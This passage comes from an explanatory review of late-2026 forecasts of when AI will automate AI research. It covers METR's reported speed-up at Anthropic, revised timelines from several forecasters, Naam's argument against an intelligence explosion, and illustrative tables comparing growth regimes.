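In November, METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led to a much bigger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. Also in August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. He and his colleagues now all think it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

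They used several methods, which make different assumptions about the pace of progress:

| Method | Assumption | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Automation speeds up progress further | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Progress continues at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the capabilities index | Each point adds more than the one before | July or December 2027 |
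| Share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | Exponential growth | Mid-2028 |

The second row gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes that progress only continues at its recent pace, so the revision came mostly from a new estimate of how fast AI is improving now. The gap between the first two rows is only partly due to the regime, because the simulations in the first row usually also start with better research taste. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

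A forecast can depend as much on the shape of the curve as on the data. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches 99% in April 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and neither allows for the possibility that the last few per cent of tasks are much harder than the rest.

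Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress is such a large effect. Training compute grows at its own rate, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Assuming that labour and experiments contribute equally to software research, with a σ of 1, she calculates that labour must become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up ideas faster, so after several months the required increase is larger, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold. If σ were close to zero, no increase in labour could have doubled overall progress. If AI really caused the acceleration, METR's finding is therefore evidence against the most severe shortage of experiments.

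Like Mowshowitz, Cotra makes a naive extrapolation, which leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also shows why the acceleration might not compound. AI's contribution has to keep growing just to keep progress at twice its old rate.

### Forecasts by judgement

Before these revisions, people who forecast by judgement mostly expected less acceleration. In a 2025 METR pilot study, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. If METR's later estimate is right, one company got halfway to a tripled rate within about a year.

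People at AI companies are more confident. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI has a similar date, March 2028, for an automated researcher, but as a goal rather than a probability estimate. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can do research projects that take people months. These dates are all for AI capabilities, so someone could accept them all and still think that progress would slow down afterwards because r is below 1.

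Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar split when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected AI to progress from an assistant that speeds up coding, to a collaborator that handles parts of a project, to a system that runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and seven of them were found through a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously.

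Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts METR's findings but has not moved as far as the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting.

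### Naam's case against an explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam expects very rapid progress but no runaway acceleration soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. He published this in September, before METR's report, and acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

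Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. METR's study partly answers this, because it measured how fast a company's models were improving rather than how well AI did on isolated research tasks. If a hard part of the work had been holding back the rest, progress should not have doubled. But as Bot Mutiny notes, METR's conclusion covers only the models' abilities on well-specified tasks. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents failed to produce publishable papers, which is still good evidence for Naam's point where research is open-ended.

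Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic sped up once, which is not runaway acceleration. The speed-up looks smaller when METR includes other companies' models, and METR suggests two possible reasons. Earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks, which would make the smaller figure less informative.

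He also argues that progress gets harder and takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. Cotra's calculation includes the same effect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, which suggests returns to research are higher than he had thought. The strength of that reply depends on how long the new methods keep making progress easier. If reinforcement learning opened up a batch of easy improvements, returns will fall again as researchers use them up.

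Naam's central claim, that the loop is far too weak, rests on a model by Cunningham and colleagues. Their own calibration is less pessimistic. It puts the gain at 9% per index point against a threshold of 15%, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. Naam says it would need to be five to ten times as strong, which implies a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point with the same threshold. The calibration gives a similar gain with METR's lower survey figures, or when labour has a weight of one-third, so Naam's estimate is defensible.

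Davidson thinks the link from better models to more research labour has turned out much stronger than he expected, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. As a rough check, staff reported about a fourfold gain in labour with Mythos Preview and about a 12-fold gain with later internal models. This tripling meets the 15% threshold only if the later models score no more than about seven points higher on the index. If they score 15 points higher, the gain is about 7% a point. The gain in total research effort would be smaller, because these figures are for labour alone.

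Davidson sees METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He argues that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing rules out the tightest bottlenecks, but not ones that appear later. It also leaves open whether the best algorithms depend on ever-larger training runs. Naam could therefore be wrong about how soon AI will automate research and still be right that no explosion will follow.

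### The same forecast in different regimes

The straight-line forecast from November shows how much the regime matters. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and puts a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027, 14 months from the start of November 2026. If the recent pace is twice the old one, reaching the same milestone at the old pace would take 28 months.

The table keeps this distance fixed and changes only how the pace develops. In every row, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Software efficiency used to triple each year, so its growth rate must now be about 3.4 times as high to double the pace of overall progress. The last column gives the date for a second milestone, as far beyond the first as the first is from the starting point. All the dates are illustrative, not forecasts.

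| What happens to software progress | First milestone | Second milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend: it returns to its old rate at once | March 2029 | July 2031 |
| One-time speed-up: research effort jumps, then grows at its old rate | June 2028 | June 2030 |
| The original forecast: it stays at its recent rate | End of 2027 | March 2029 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration: each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15% | September 2027 | January 2028 |

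The second and fourth rows use the running example with r = 1.5 (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4). In the second row, research effort rises to about 7.6 times its old trend, which is enough to double overall progress at first. The growth rate then gradually falls back as ideas get harder to find. The third row requires AI's contribution to keep growing, even though it looks like the neutral choice. In the fourth row, all the growth in research effort comes from AI's discoveries.

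The choice of regime moves the date of the first milestone by 18 months. Uncertainty about the present pace matters almost as much. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. For the same amount of progress, a constant pace of 1.3 gives August 2028, while a constant pace of 3 gives August 2027.

The gap between the slowest and fastest regimes grows to three and a half years for the second milestone. With self-sustaining acceleration, the second milestone comes four months after the first, compared with 28 months on the steady trend. The equation's singularity would follow in March 2028, so a minimum generation time or a ceiling on software efficiency would have to slow progress before then. A forecaster who assumes the wrong regime can therefore get the date of the first superhuman AI researcher roughly right, but not the date of the second milestone.
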